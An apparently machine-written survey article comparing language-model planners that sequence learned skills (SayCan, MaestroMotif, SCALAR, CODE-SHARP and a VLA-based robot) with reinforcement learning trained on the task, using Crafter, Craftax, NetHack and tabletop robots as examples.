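# Language-model planners over learned skills, compared with reinforcement learning on the task

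## Planners, skills and what "zero-shot" means here

A language-model planner over learned skills is a control system with two layers. The lower layer is a library of skills, which are neural-network policies each trained to perform one short behaviour, such as finding a staircase or placing an object. The upper layer is the planner, which selects the next skill to run. The planner is either a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) or a program written by one. The aim is for a new task to need only a new plan, with no further training. Researchers usually compare this arrangement with training by trial and error on the new task and with letting the language model choose every small action.

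*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. To make an iron pickaxe, the player must gather wood for a table, make a wood pickaxe at the table, mine stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace, collect coal and iron, and then stand near both the table and the furnace. Meanwhile, food, water and rest run down, and zombies attack. The last step, making the iron pickaxe, is one of the game's 17 actions, and it has no effect if any ingredient is missing.

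When a language model chooses every keypress, knowing the recipe is easier than carrying it out. The Crafter prompt in *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, lists the ingredients beside the action, but the model still has to make a very long series of moves, one square at a time, and stay alive while doing so. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) that separates knowing what to do from being able to do it. When language models could write code that called high-level commands, they crafted complex items more than half the time. With only low-level controls, the same approach reached a 70% success rate on basic items and failed completely on complex ones.

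A learner that starts from random key presses has a different problem, because it almost never succeeds by chance. Hafner's random agent made a wood pickaxe in 0.3% of episodes and a stone one in 0.0%. If the only reward came with the iron pickaxe, such an agent would have almost nothing to learn from. Hafner's trained agents had an easier task because they earned a reward for each of 22 achievements, but with all three learning algorithms they still made the iron pickaxe in 0.0% of episodes within a million steps. Human experts, after instructions and some hours of practice, made it in 26 of 100 games.

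The amount of training matters a great deal, though. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster and trained PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm) for a billion steps. With a reward for every achievement, PPO came within about 10% of the maximum return in 51 minutes on one graphics processor. Trial and error can therefore work on this sort of task, but it needs rewards along the way and a very fast simulator, and a robot in a kitchen rarely has either.

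### Reinforcement learning and options

The formal vocabulary for all this comes largely from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent perceives the state s_t of its environment and chooses a primitive action a_t, such as a key press or a joint movement. One step later it receives a number, the reward r_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state. A policy π assigns a probability π(s, a) to each available action in each state. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, so as to raise the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

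V^π(s) = E[ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + … | s_t = s ]

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. This is a second reason why an agent learns so little from distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a thousand steps adds only about 0.00004 to the value of the starting state. Task-specific reinforcement learning means running this procedure on the reward of the same task the agent will be tested on.

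An option packages many primitive actions into one choice. Sutton and colleagues define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that picks primitive actions while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Opening a door is one example of an option. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. In Crafter, a "collect iron" option could start whenever the player holds a stone pickaxe and stop once iron is in the inventory. Options can also time out, which is useful when a skill gets stuck. A primitive action is an option that lasts exactly one step.

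A higher-level policy, called a policy over options, chooses which option to run. The literature on language-model planners usually calls it a policy over skills. In state s_t it selects an option whose initiation set contains s_t. That option controls every action until it terminates, say k steps later, and the policy over options then chooses again from state s_{t+k}. An option may end in a state where the next one cannot begin. Sutton and colleagues define a sequence of options so that the agent skips the second option if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. Skipping an option may be harmless for a traveller who has other options available, but it usually means failure for a robot halfway through a recipe.

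In the original framework, the agent learns or computes its policy over options from rewards. A language-model planner uses knowledge from pretraining instead. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) writes the policy over skills as a function π: G × S → Ω, where G is the set of tasks a person can describe in words, S the set of states and Ω the set of options. Changing the task description changes the sequence of skills but leaves the skill networks unchanged.

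The planner also needs a readable description of each skill, which a neural network does not provide. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore pair every skill with a symbolic summary of what must hold beforehand and what changes afterwards. For "Make Iron Pickaxe", the preconditions are a placed table and furnace, a stone pickaxe, and enough wood, iron and coal. The effects are that the player gains an iron pickaxe and uses up some materials. The preconditions serve as I, and the positive effects supply the test in β. This summary is convenient for planning, but it leaves out a lot. For example, a skill can satisfy "has iron" and still leave the player beside a monster with hardly any health.

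### From plausible plans to working robots

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models plan when nothing ties the plan to an agent's abilities. They asked for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast, in a simulated home called VirtualHome. Ten people judged whether each plan would achieve the task, and the simulator tested whether it could run. The judges accepted plans from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, 78% of the time, but only 8% of its plans could run. Some steps used words that the simulator did not accept, such as "open TV" instead of "switch on TV", and a plan could also fail by leaving out an obvious step, like opening the fridge before taking the milk.

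To fix this, they added a second, smaller language model that replaced each step with the closest in meaning of 47,522 permitted steps before GPT-3 wrote the next one. Together with a better-chosen example in the prompt, this raised executability to 73% but lowered the judges' approval to 66%. The judges accepted human-written plans only 70% of the time, but the people who wrote those had to use a restrictive programming interface, so the figures do not show that GPT-3 planned better than people. The planner also had no information about what was in the room, and Huang and colleagues assumed that some controller could carry out a step like "grab cup".

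A few months later, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) added the controller in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their system, SayCan, ran on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Its planner could choose only among short skills that the robot had already learned. It scored each skill on its usefulness for the instruction and on a learned estimate of whether it would succeed from the current state. The team tried 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to a request to clear up a spilled drink. In the mock kitchen where the skills had been trained, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was therefore almost as accurate in the new room, and most of the drop in successful executions came from the skills.

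SayCan also gives an early indication of what the planner contributes. When Ahn and colleagues removed the language model and fed the full instructions directly to the network that carried out the skills, the robot completed none of the 101 instructions. That network had learned to follow short commands, so the result does not show how well a network trained on the long instructions would have done.

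Today's planners are much stronger than GPT-3 or the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model behind SayCan. Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, which writes its policy over skills as Python code and runs tests to correct it. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 models, which take camera images as input and can reason at length before answering. Even these are no longer the newest models. Current models would avoid many of the planning errors from 2022, so percentages from that year are best read as evidence about how these systems are put together.

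Some related agents have planners of similar strength but no learned skills. Voyager (2023) plays Minecraft by writing programs, which it collects in a library. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that these programs call ready-made commands from a programming interface called Mineflayer, so the agent never has to learn low-level control. The equivalent in robotics is motion primitives, hand-programmed routines such as grasping at a given point. Results from such systems are evidence about planning, but much weaker evidence about whether learned skills still work when a planner combines them in sequence.

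### NetHack, Craftax and the tabletop

Much of the evidence from games comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that displays its world as text characters. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a test bed for reinforcement learning. The player descends through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet and then has to escape with it. The game generates new levels every time, so memorizing a route doesn't help. It offers 93 actions, and a successful expert game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns. Experiments with planners mostly use tasks from the early part of the game, such as reaching the Gnomish Mines, a side branch whose entrance is on one of levels two to four, or the Oracle, a character found on one of levels five to nine.

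Craftax comes in two versions. Craftax-Classic is the fast copy of Crafter on which PPO did well. The full game adds ideas from NetHack and has nine floors, 43 actions, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. One of its designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run. Matthews and colleagues set a standard budget of one billion steps, which they equate to more than six years of continuous human play. Full Craftax has its own Gnomish Mines, and a player must kill eight orcs before going in, so a success rate for "the Gnomish Mines" means quite different things in Craftax and NetHack.

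In tabletop manipulation, one or two robot arms move objects on a table. In a simple version that Ahn and colleagues released as a public demonstration, one arm sorts coloured blocks into matching bowls. Hu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a simulated two-armed ALOHA robot and some on a real one. The actions are continuous movements of the arm and gripper rather than choices among keys. Trial and error on a physical robot is also slow, so reusing existing skills is more attractive than in a game that runs a billion steps in an hour.

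The skills in recent robot systems often come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Hu and colleagues write it as a policy π(a | o, l), where a is the movement, o the current observation and l an instruction such as "put the red mug on the blue plate". One VLA can serve as a library of skills because each instruction selects a different behaviour. But VLAs train mainly on short recordings and tend to perform poorly on long tasks. Hu and colleagues therefore put a planner above the VLA. The planner issues one instruction, waits until a termination condition is met, then checks the scene again and issues the next. Their control loop has a policy and a termination condition but no initiation set, so the planner has to determine whether an instruction makes sense in the current scene.

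### Three uses of "zero-shot"

Researchers who work on these systems use "zero-shot" in at least three ways, and a comparison can mislead anyone who confuses them.

Sometimes "zero-shot" means only that nobody updated the model's weights. Huang and colleagues use the term in their title, yet every prompt contained an example of another household task with its plan. Their improved method chose the example most similar to the current task from a set of 204. Many people who work on language models would call this one-shot prompting.

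More often, zero-shot means that the system has had no training on the tested task, although its skills may have trained at length in the same environment. Most of the evidence on planners and reinforcement learning concerns this case. When Ahn and colleagues call SayCan zero-shot, they mean that the robot needed no additional training for the 101 instructions, though its skills had already required a great deal. A good zero-shot result of this kind shows that the system can perform a new task without further training, but not how much training its skills required.

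Reinforcement learning has a stricter, formal definition of zero-shot. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues consider a family of problems that share their states, actions and dynamics and differ only in the reward function. The agent may see rewards in training, provided these carry no information about the test tasks. At test time it receives a new reward function and must act well at once, without fine-tuning, explicit planning or much computation. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) sets out the same goal. The ban on planning excludes most of the systems discussed so far. Di Ventura and colleagues justify it by arguing that planning creates behaviour the trained system did not already contain. Language-model planners are meant to do this by combining old skills into new behaviour, so SayCan and MaestroMotif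 are zero-shot only in the looser sense.

Finally, zero-shot can mean no training in the environment at all. A general-purpose language model that reads a description of the NetHack screen and picks each action is zero-shot in this sense, even if its pretraining text included players' guides to the game. Klissarov and colleagues list such a model under "Zero-shot" in their results, alongside MaestroMotif, whose skills were trained in NetHack by reinforcement learning. Both labels are defensible, since neither system trained on the tested tasks. But a gap between their scores measures the value of the trained skills as well as the planning.

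## How a planner selects and runs skills

Most of these systems run the same basic loop. Hu and colleagues described it for robots because published designs differed in so many details that it was unclear which ones mattered. With small changes, it also describes game-playing agents. In each pass, the system first adds an observation, such as a camera image or the current game screen, to its memory. The planner then reads the memory and the task, chooses a skill, and chooses again when that skill terminates.

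```
given a task g
memory ← empty
while the episode is not over:
    o ← observe()
    memory ← update(memory, o)
    l ← planner(memory, g)        # name a skill or write an instruction
    repeat:
        a ← skill(o, l)           # one primitive action
        o ← act(a)
    until termination(o, l, elapsed time) or the episode is over
```

The inner loop runs many times for each pass of the outer loop. A robot arm needs new commands several times a second, and a large model is too slow and expensive to supply them.

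Hu and colleagues also write the whole system as a single policy made of two factors. If m_t is the memory at time t, the probability of an action a_t is

π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, g) = Σ_l π_skill(a_t | o_t, l) · π_planner(l | m_t, g)

The sum runs over every instruction l that the planner might issue. Each term multiplies the chance that the planner issues l by the chance that the skill responds to l with this action. The formula applies when the planner chooses l, which then stays fixed until the termination condition holds.

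The task g appears only in the planner's factor, so the skill network never receives the long instruction. A network that can follow only short instructions such as "pick up the mug" can therefore take part in a long task. But the skill has no access to anything the planner leaves out of l. For example, a network told only to pick up the mug may grip it by the handle, even if the robot has to hang it on a hook next.

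Memory can take several forms. In the standard set-up of Hu and colleagues, the planner receives the last three exchanges and a written description of the scene from a separate model call. They also tried longer histories and summaries. In one version, the system first ran ten episodes of the same task, and a model then summarised what the robot's controller could and could not do. This version involved no weight updates, but the planner benefited from practice on the tested task, so the version is zero-shot only in the weakest of the senses described above.

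### When a skill hands back control

The simplest termination condition is a fixed time. Hu and colleagues usually let the VLA follow each instruction for eight seconds before the planner checks the scene again, whether or not the robot has finished. The planner can repeat the instruction if the arm is still reaching for the mug. But a robot that finishes after three seconds may spend the other five on unwanted actions.

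With a success check, the planner instead waits until a verifier judges that the agent has reached the current subgoal. Hu and colleagues used a vision-language model as the verifier. In simulation, they gave it the simulator's exact record of the scene to make it as accurate as possible, but no such record was available on the real robot. A success check also needs a time limit in case the skill gets stuck.

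The planner can also predict how long a skill will take, writing the expected time in the same reply as the instruction, for example six seconds to pick up a banana. This needs no verifier, but the planner has to set the time before the robot moves, and the same skill may take much longer on one attempt than on another.

In games, the termination condition is usually a short piece of code that reads the game state and returns true or false. Zabounidis and colleagues test for a stone pickaxe with one line that checks whether the pickaxe level in the inventory is at least 2. The function in MaestroMotif, the NetHack system of Klissarov and colleagues, checks how long the skill has run, whether the player has changed level, and whether a shopkeeper or an altar is within reach. If either is, the current skill stops at once.

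Coded predicates take almost no compute to run, but the code can be wrong. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) had a language model write the success conditions for skills in Craftax-Classic. They later audited the conditions and found that 9.6% were wrong, with all the errors concerning fighting. The code counted a creature as killed when it disappeared, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the player's sight.

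Even a correct predicate can miss side effects. Zabounidis and colleagues check what a skill gains but assume what it uses up, so a "mine stone" skill can pass its test after wasting wood the next skill needs.

### Choosing one skill at a time

SayCan, the kitchen robot of Ahn and colleagues, has a fixed list of skills, each with a short label in words. It multiplies the two estimates described earlier:

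score = p(label | g, steps so far) × p(success | s, label)

The planner scores each skill by multiplying two factors. The first is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's label as the next step. The second comes from a value function that the robot learned by reinforcement learning. Because the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value can serve as a rough probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, the system adds that skill's label to the prompt, and the scoring repeats until "done" has the highest score.

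Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple on the table and no apple is in view. With made-up numbers, the language model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3, so on its own it would choose to pick up an apple the robot can't see. But the skills' chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each skill's probability by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple.

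The fixed list rules out the unusable steps that Huang and colleagues ran into, but the language model has to score every label on the list, so the computation grows with the number of skills. In the original system, the language model received no images, and its only information about the room came from the success estimates. If the robot dropped the apple, the prompt still listed "pick up the apple" as a step already taken. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the system did not easily react when a skill failed despite a high success estimate.

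Hu and colleagues use a vision-language model as the planner. It writes its own instructions for the VLA rather than choosing them from a fixed list, so it can include details such as which plate or which side of the table. It can also interpret instructions that would confuse the VLA. In one task, the robot must put "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate, and the planner can turn this into an instruction about a mug.

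A planner that checks the scene again every few seconds can also correct mistakes. In one recorded run on the real ALOHA robot, the arm put a piece of fruit in the wrong place, and a later instruction corrected the error. However, this planner has no equivalent of SayCan's success estimate, so it may write a sensible instruction that the VLA cannot follow, and the VLA will still move the arm.

Frequent model calls also take time. Hu and colleagues allow two minutes per trial, so switching every eight seconds gives at most 15 instructions, and describing the scene adds another model call each time. They tested only scenes in which nothing moves by itself and assumed that delays do not matter. NetHack also stays still between the player's moves, but its games are very long, so the delays add up. A kitchen with people in it keeps changing while the model runs.

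### Writing the choices as a program

Klissarov and colleagues avoid these delays in MaestroMotif by calling the language model only before the episode starts. For each task, the model writes a Python program that returns the name of the next skill during play. MaestroMotif has five NetHack skills. The Discoverer explores the current level, picks up items and fights. The Descender and the Ascender look for staircases down and up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

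One of their tasks is to reach the Oracle's level, but only after discovering the Gnomish Mines and eating there when hungry. The core of the program that the model wrote amounts to this:

```
if the Mines are not yet explored:   head for the Mines, then run Discoverer
else if no food eaten yet:           run Discoverer
else if not in the main dungeon:     climb back to it
else if depth is less than 9:        run Descender
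else:                                run Discoverer
```

A program with a few variables can handle a task that takes thousands of key presses, because it tracks which stage comes next and the skills do the rest. Unlike a plain list of steps, a program can also count, repeat and branch.

Before play, the language model tests its program by writing a small simulation of the game that prints which skill the program selects on each turn. It then checks the printout to see whether the sequence fits the task. If not, it revises the program, up to three times. A finished program takes about 9,000 tokens of model output on average, which costs a few cents and takes less than a minute, according to Klissarov and colleagues.

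The published program shows how such a test can miss a mistake. Its variable for whether the player has eaten becomes true as soon as the program starts the Discoverer in the Mines, even if the player has found no food. The test could not reveal this, because the same model wrote the simulation and could repeat its mistake there. Klissarov and colleagues later have the model write further code that reads such variables from the game itself, which should correct the problem. They also say that the test is not foolproof, and suggest letting the model revise the program based on how it runs in the real game.

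The model also gets more help than the one-sentence task suggests. The prompt for this task describes how the two branches of the dungeon connect, points to existing methods for travelling between them, and gives running the Discoverer in the Mines as the way to find food. Most of the plan is therefore already in the prompt, and the model has to turn it into working code.

### Planning a stone pickaxe

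SCALAR, by Zabounidis and colleagues, gives the language model a narrower role. The model reads a game tutorial and writes down each skill's preconditions and effects, and an ordinary search program works out the order. The search follows STRIPS, a 1971 planning method that describes a situation as a set of facts. Each skill's effects add some facts and remove others. The search works backward from the goal, looking for skills that provide the missing facts, then for skills that meet the preconditions of those skills, until it reaches something the player can do immediately.

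A stone pickaxe is a convenient example. Recipes vary between versions of the game, so assume that a table costs 4 wood, a wooden pickaxe 1 wood, and a stone pickaxe 1 wood and 1 stone. Assume too that trees and rocks stand close to the table. The search works back from the stone pickaxe to the stone, from the stone to the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it, and from there to the table and the trees. The wood adds up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which gives this plan:

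| Skill, in planned order | Needs beforehand | Uses up | Player then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 6 wood | nothing | nothing | 6 wood |
| Place table | 4 wood | 4 wood | 2 wood |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 1 wood, table nearby | 1 wood | 1 wood, wooden pickaxe |
| Mine 1 stone | wooden pickaxe | nothing | 1 wood, 1 stone, wooden pickaxe |
| Make stone pickaxe | 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby | 1 wood, 1 stone | both pickaxes |

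The search can produce an impossible plan only if the language model has described a skill incorrectly. SCALAR fixes many of these errors during training by comparing the descriptions with successful runs.

"Table nearby" stops being true when the player walks away. Zabounidis and colleagues call such effects ephemeral and replace them with the requirements for producing them again. The requirement for the stone pickaxe then becomes 5 wood and 1 stone, which is enough to build a new table wherever the player is.

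In CODE-SHARP, Bornemann and colleagues do without a complete plan. Each skill carries an ordered list of conditions, and each condition points to another skill that can make it true. For the stone pickaxe, Bornemann and colleagues give three conditions. With the other skills filled in to match the recipe above, the lists look like this:

- Make stone pickaxe: at least 1 wood, otherwise collect wood; at least 1 stone, otherwise mine stone; table nearby, otherwise place a table.
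- Mine stone: a wooden pickaxe, otherwise make one.
- Make wooden pickaxe: at least 1 wood, otherwise collect wood; table nearby, otherwise place a table.
- Place table: at least 4 wood, otherwise collect wood.

A recursive rule, T, uses these lists to find the skill that should be active. For a target skill σ in state s,

T(σ, s) = T(u_i, s) if c_i is the first condition of σ that fails in s
T(σ, s) = σ if every condition of σ holds in s

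Here u_i is the skill attached to condition c_i. The rule goes down the lists until it reaches a skill that can start immediately. It cannot loop, because no skill may depend on itself, even indirectly. The program reapplies the rule at every step of the game, starting from the target. A single neural network carries out all the skills, with the name of the active skill as part of its input.

A player with nothing fails the first condition and collects one wood. The first condition it now fails is having a stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires a table, which requires 4 wood, so the player keeps collecting wood. Placing the table uses up all the wood. The player then collects one more wood for the wooden pickaxe and another for the stone pickaxe, mines a stone, and makes the stone pickaxe.

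The player collects 6 wood in total, as in the STRIPS plan, but in three trips instead of one. The search adds up in advance what the whole chain needs, while the recursive rule only checks what the next skill requires. The rule is therefore somewhat less efficient when all goes well.

### Losing a piece of wood

A trained policy sometimes takes a useless action, because standard PPO training rewards it for keeping some variety in its behaviour. Zabounidis and colleagues give this as the reason their agent occasionally placed useless torches. In the example, the player might make a wooden sword while mining beside the table and use up the last piece of wood.

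In the STRIPS plan, the mining skill still succeeds because the player has a stone. The next skill is to make the stone pickaxe, but the player has no wood, so the crafting action has no effect. The step that collected wood is already over, and no later step collects more.

Planning again would solve the problem. From the new situation, the search would return a two-step plan, collecting one wood and making the pickaxe, and would take very little computation. But Zabounidis and colleagues describe running the skills in a fixed order and do not mention replanning within an episode. Sometimes the learned skill can recover without a new plan. In their example, a skill for making an iron pickaxe starts with too little iron but succeeds in the rare episodes when more iron is nearby.

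With the recursive rule, the player recovers without a new plan. On the next step, the condition "at least 1 wood" fails, so collecting wood becomes the active skill, even in the middle of mining. Mining resumes once the player has a piece of wood again.

A fixed list marks steps as finished, even though later events can undo their results. Repeating the current step does not help if the missing item came from an earlier one. Someone could add a check before every step and a way to return to earlier steps, but then the list would no longer be fixed.

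A fixed list of skills can also fail when nothing is lost. Bornemann and colleagues ran experiments in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world where the rules for combining objects change from one episode to the next. For instance, the rule for producing the red key comes from a pool of 18. No single sequence of skills works in every episode, but a plan with conditions can select different skills depending on what the agent finds.

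To measure the difference, Bornemann and colleagues had a model rewrite each skill as a complete list of prerequisites and ran the lists with the same trained network. The median success rate over the 22 achievements of Craftax-Classic fell from 94.8% to 38.9%. They attribute the drop partly to the lists' inability to adapt at each step and partly to mistakes the model made because the lists were longer and harder to write. The network had also trained under the recursive rule, which may have favoured that version. The comparison supports the argument against fixed lists, but it probably overstates how much of the gain comes from recovering after a surprise.

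Constant checking can also cause repeated interruptions. For harder tasks in full Craftax, a model combined CODE-SHARP's skills into larger programs. One published program begins by requiring the player's water level to be at least 9. Water runs down all the time, so rechecking this condition at every step would keep interrupting the player for a drink, even deep in the dungeon. Another program avoids this by applying its water condition only on the surface. Whoever writes the conditions has to decide which should stay true throughout and which need to hold only once.

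### Comparing the five methods

| System | Model calls during an episode | Reaction to surprises | What people supply | What the planner can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | One round of scoring per skill | Between skills, through the success estimates | A label for every skill, example plans, data for the success estimates | One skill at a time from a fixed list |
| The robot of Hu and colleagues | Up to 15 instructions in two minutes, plus calls to describe the scene or check success | At the next planner call | A VLA that follows instructions, and a prompt | Any sentence, including ones the VLA cannot follow |
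| MaestroMotif | None | When a skill ends or the interrupt fires, if the program covers the case | Descriptions of the skills and of when they start and stop, and facts about the game | Branches, loops, counters and memory |
| SCALAR | None | No replanning described, though a skill may cope by itself | A tutorial, a vocabulary of facts and a readable game state | An ordered sequence with quantities |
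| CODE-SHARP | None | At every step | Source code or a description of the state, and a readable game state | Branches that depend on the current state |

The systems that call no model during play are fast enough for games with thousands of steps, but they need a state that a program can read. Craftax stores the amount of wood as a number, and MaestroMotif can recognise a shopkeeper from the characters and colours on the screen. A robot's camera provides no variable for "the mug is upside down", so someone would have to build a detector for every such fact. This is a good reason for robot systems to keep using a vision-language model.

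A program written entirely in advance also responds only to events its author foresaw, whereas a vision-language planner can respond to a spilled drink that nobody mentioned. Such programs therefore work better in predictable environments. NetHack's levels vary, but its staircases, shops and altars always work the same way, so a short program can accomplish a lot.

The methods also differ in how they track past events. MaestroMotif's programs have variables, so they can carry out an instruction like "visit the first three levels in turn until you have defeated 25 monsters". In CODE-SHARP, the code for a skill receives only the current and previous states. It can test whether the player has killed eight orcs, because Craftax keeps that count in its state, but not whether the player has ever stood on a certain square.

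SCALAR's plans are the most restricted. A requirement cannot contain "or", so no skill can require "a sword or a bow". The order of skills is also fixed, even where it makes no difference. In full Craftax, SCALAR's agent does not look for the way down to the Gnomish Mines until it has killed the required eight orcs, although it could have searched between fights. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest using a plan to set the necessary order and a learned policy to choose among the skills whose order does not matter.

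The methods can be combined. When Bornemann and colleagues tested CODE-SHARP on new tasks with up to 11 stages, a language model wrote a program for each task, as in MaestroMotif. The program chose the stages, and the recursive rule handled the prerequisites within them. This division makes sense because many tasks share prerequisites, and the model does not have to write them out each time.

### What no combination of skills can do

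All five methods are limited by their available skills, and better planning cannot remove that limit. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks there may be no combination of skills that gives a satisfactory result. None of their five NetHack skills is for throwing daggers at a distant enemy. The Discoverer might do this during a fight, but no program can call for it specifically.

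How a skill does its job can also limit the planner. In the Descender's training description, going down is urgent and the player should avoid staying on the same level. A program can alternate the Descender with the Discoverer, but it cannot make the Descender more cautious when the player is badly hurt. A policy trained on the whole task could learn to be more cautious in that situation.

In theory, adding all primitive actions to the library would make any behaviour possible, since they count as options too. But the planner would then be back to choosing individual key presses.

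The limit is harder to see with a VLA, because it has no list of skills and may follow instructions that were not in its training data. The planner cannot know in advance which instructions will work. Hu and colleagues tried ten practice episodes, which is one way to find out, but it requires some experience with the task.

Combined skills can also achieve more than their names suggest. The Gnomish Mines in Craftax are dark, and CODE-SHARP produced one skill for walking to the edge of the lit area and another for placing a torch there. Each new torch extends the lit area. When a third skill used the torch skill as a prerequisite, the agent kept alternating between walking and placing torches, and so explored the Mines.

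Still, the torches worked because both necessary behaviours were already in the library. If a behaviour is missing, someone has to train it. Klissarov and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose skills with the eventual tasks in mind, which is difficult when the aim is to handle tasks nobody has thought of yet.

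## How the skills are trained, and what that costs

The network that carries out a skill when the planner calls it starts out acting at random. To learn by trial and error, it needs a reward specific to that skill and plenty of practice in situations where the skill can be used. In MaestroMotif, for example, the Merchant skill learns nothing about selling until the player can reach a shop alive. Training methods differ mainly in how they supply the reward and the practice.

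### Rewards from a language model's preferences

A reward for "explore this level and stay alive" is hard to write because NetHack has no single number that measures it. MaestroMotif gets its rewards from a language model's preferences, a method that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Motif*. Without ever playing the game, the language model reads short descriptions of two game situations and chooses the one that better fits a skill. For the Ascender skill, it is prompted to prefer players who go up a level and to dislike staying on the same one, "no matter the consequences". The method relies on judging being easier than playing. A model that can't steer a character through a dungeon may still correctly prefer finding a staircase to bumping into a wall.

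A much smaller network then learns to predict these choices. It gives each situation s a score r_φ(s), where φ stands for the network's weights. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first situation is the preferred one:

P_φ(s_1 ≻ s_2) = exp(r_φ(s_1)) / [ exp(r_φ(s_1)) + exp(r_φ(s_2)) ]

Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss:

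L(φ) = −E[ 1[y = 1] log P_φ(s_1 ≻ s_2) + 1[y = 2] log P_φ(s_2 ≻ s_1) ]

Here y is the language model's choice, 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the compared pairs. If the two situations score 1 and 0, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.31 if the language model chose the first and 1.31 if it chose the second, so training changes the scores most where they disagree with the language model's choices. When the language model chooses neither, an extra term moves the two scores closer together.

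The raw scores would make a poor reward because an agent could collect the same one repeatedly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore ignore every score below a high threshold, the 85th percentile for most skills. They also divide the reward by the cube of the number of times the same observation has appeared in the last 20 steps, so a count of two reduces the reward to an eighth of its usual value.

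The language model also needs enough information to judge. In *Motif*, it read only the messages that NetHack prints, such as a report that a monster has died. Those were too vague for training separate skills, so MaestroMotif adds the player's dungeon level and experience level and shows what has changed over the last 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level, and leaving out only the changes lowered it by a similar amount. The changes matter because a single snapshot doesn't show whether a "hungry" player has just recovered from fainting or has neglected to eat.

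### Training five skills together

MaestroMotif uses a training schedule to bring the player to places such as shops, which a reward alone does not do. A person describes the schedule in words, and a language model turns the description into Python code. The schedule alternates between exploring a level and taking the stairs, down to a maximum depth and then back up. The Merchant skill takes over if a shopkeeper comes within reach, and the Worshipper skill takes over if an altar does. All five skills learn during the same episodes, each from its own reward.

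When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in its own episodes rather than on a shared schedule, most of the skills failed to learn to maximise their own rewards. With the shared schedule, the simpler skills improved first and then took the player to places where the harder ones could be trained. Nobody had to design that order, but it depended on a person who knew NetHack well enough to describe a sensible route through the dungeon.

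One neural network carries out all five skills, and an extra input indicates which skill is active. When Klissarov and colleagues instead gave each skill its own final layer on top of a shared network, performance collapsed. They suspect that the skills' updates to the shared layers interfered with one another, because the Discoverer runs almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

SCALAR shows that separate heads can work. Zabounidis and colleagues share the first layer of the network among all skills and give each skill its own later layers. On the skill of killing eight orcs, sharing one or two layers gave about 60% success, compared with about 50% for both fully separate networks and a single shared one. SCALAR concentrates on one new skill at a time and gives each skill more layers of its own, which may explain why it avoided the collapse seen in MaestroMotif. That collapse is therefore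 evidence about MaestroMotif's set-up and doesn't show that separate heads fail in general.

### Correcting wrong recipes

SCALAR needs less help from a person who knows the game. Given a goal such as collecting a diamond, the language model (GPT-5) describes the skills and writes code for each one's reward and success test. The system discards any skill that the player could never reach or that duplicates an existing one. For the diamond, it kept 8 of 12 proposed skills.

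The skills are then trained in the order of the plan. The agent runs the skills it already has until the next skill's preconditions hold, and practises the new skill from there. Once the new skill succeeds 30% of the time, training moves on to the next one. This threshold is low, but raising it made little difference to the final result for most goals. Killing eight orcs was an exception. Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% improved success on that goal from 15–20% to about 30%, probably because the agent arrived in better health and a better position.

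The language model's initial plan required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before the diamond, when 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. Its estimates apparently reflected the rules of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron. Extra gathering wastes training time and gives the player more chances to die.

To correct such mistakes, Zabounidis and colleagues use trajectory analysis. As soon as a skill starts to succeed, the language model reads records of ten successful attempts and compares them with its description of the skill. If the description was wrong, the system corrects it, discards the half-trained policy and starts training the skill again. The records cover the whole attempt because the player may have picked up a missing ingredient along the way. If a skill never succeeds, the language model reads records of the failures instead.

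The tutorial omits some requirements. To eat a plant in Craftax-Classic, the player must survive for about 600 steps while it ripens. In successful attempts, the player also slept, ate and drank.

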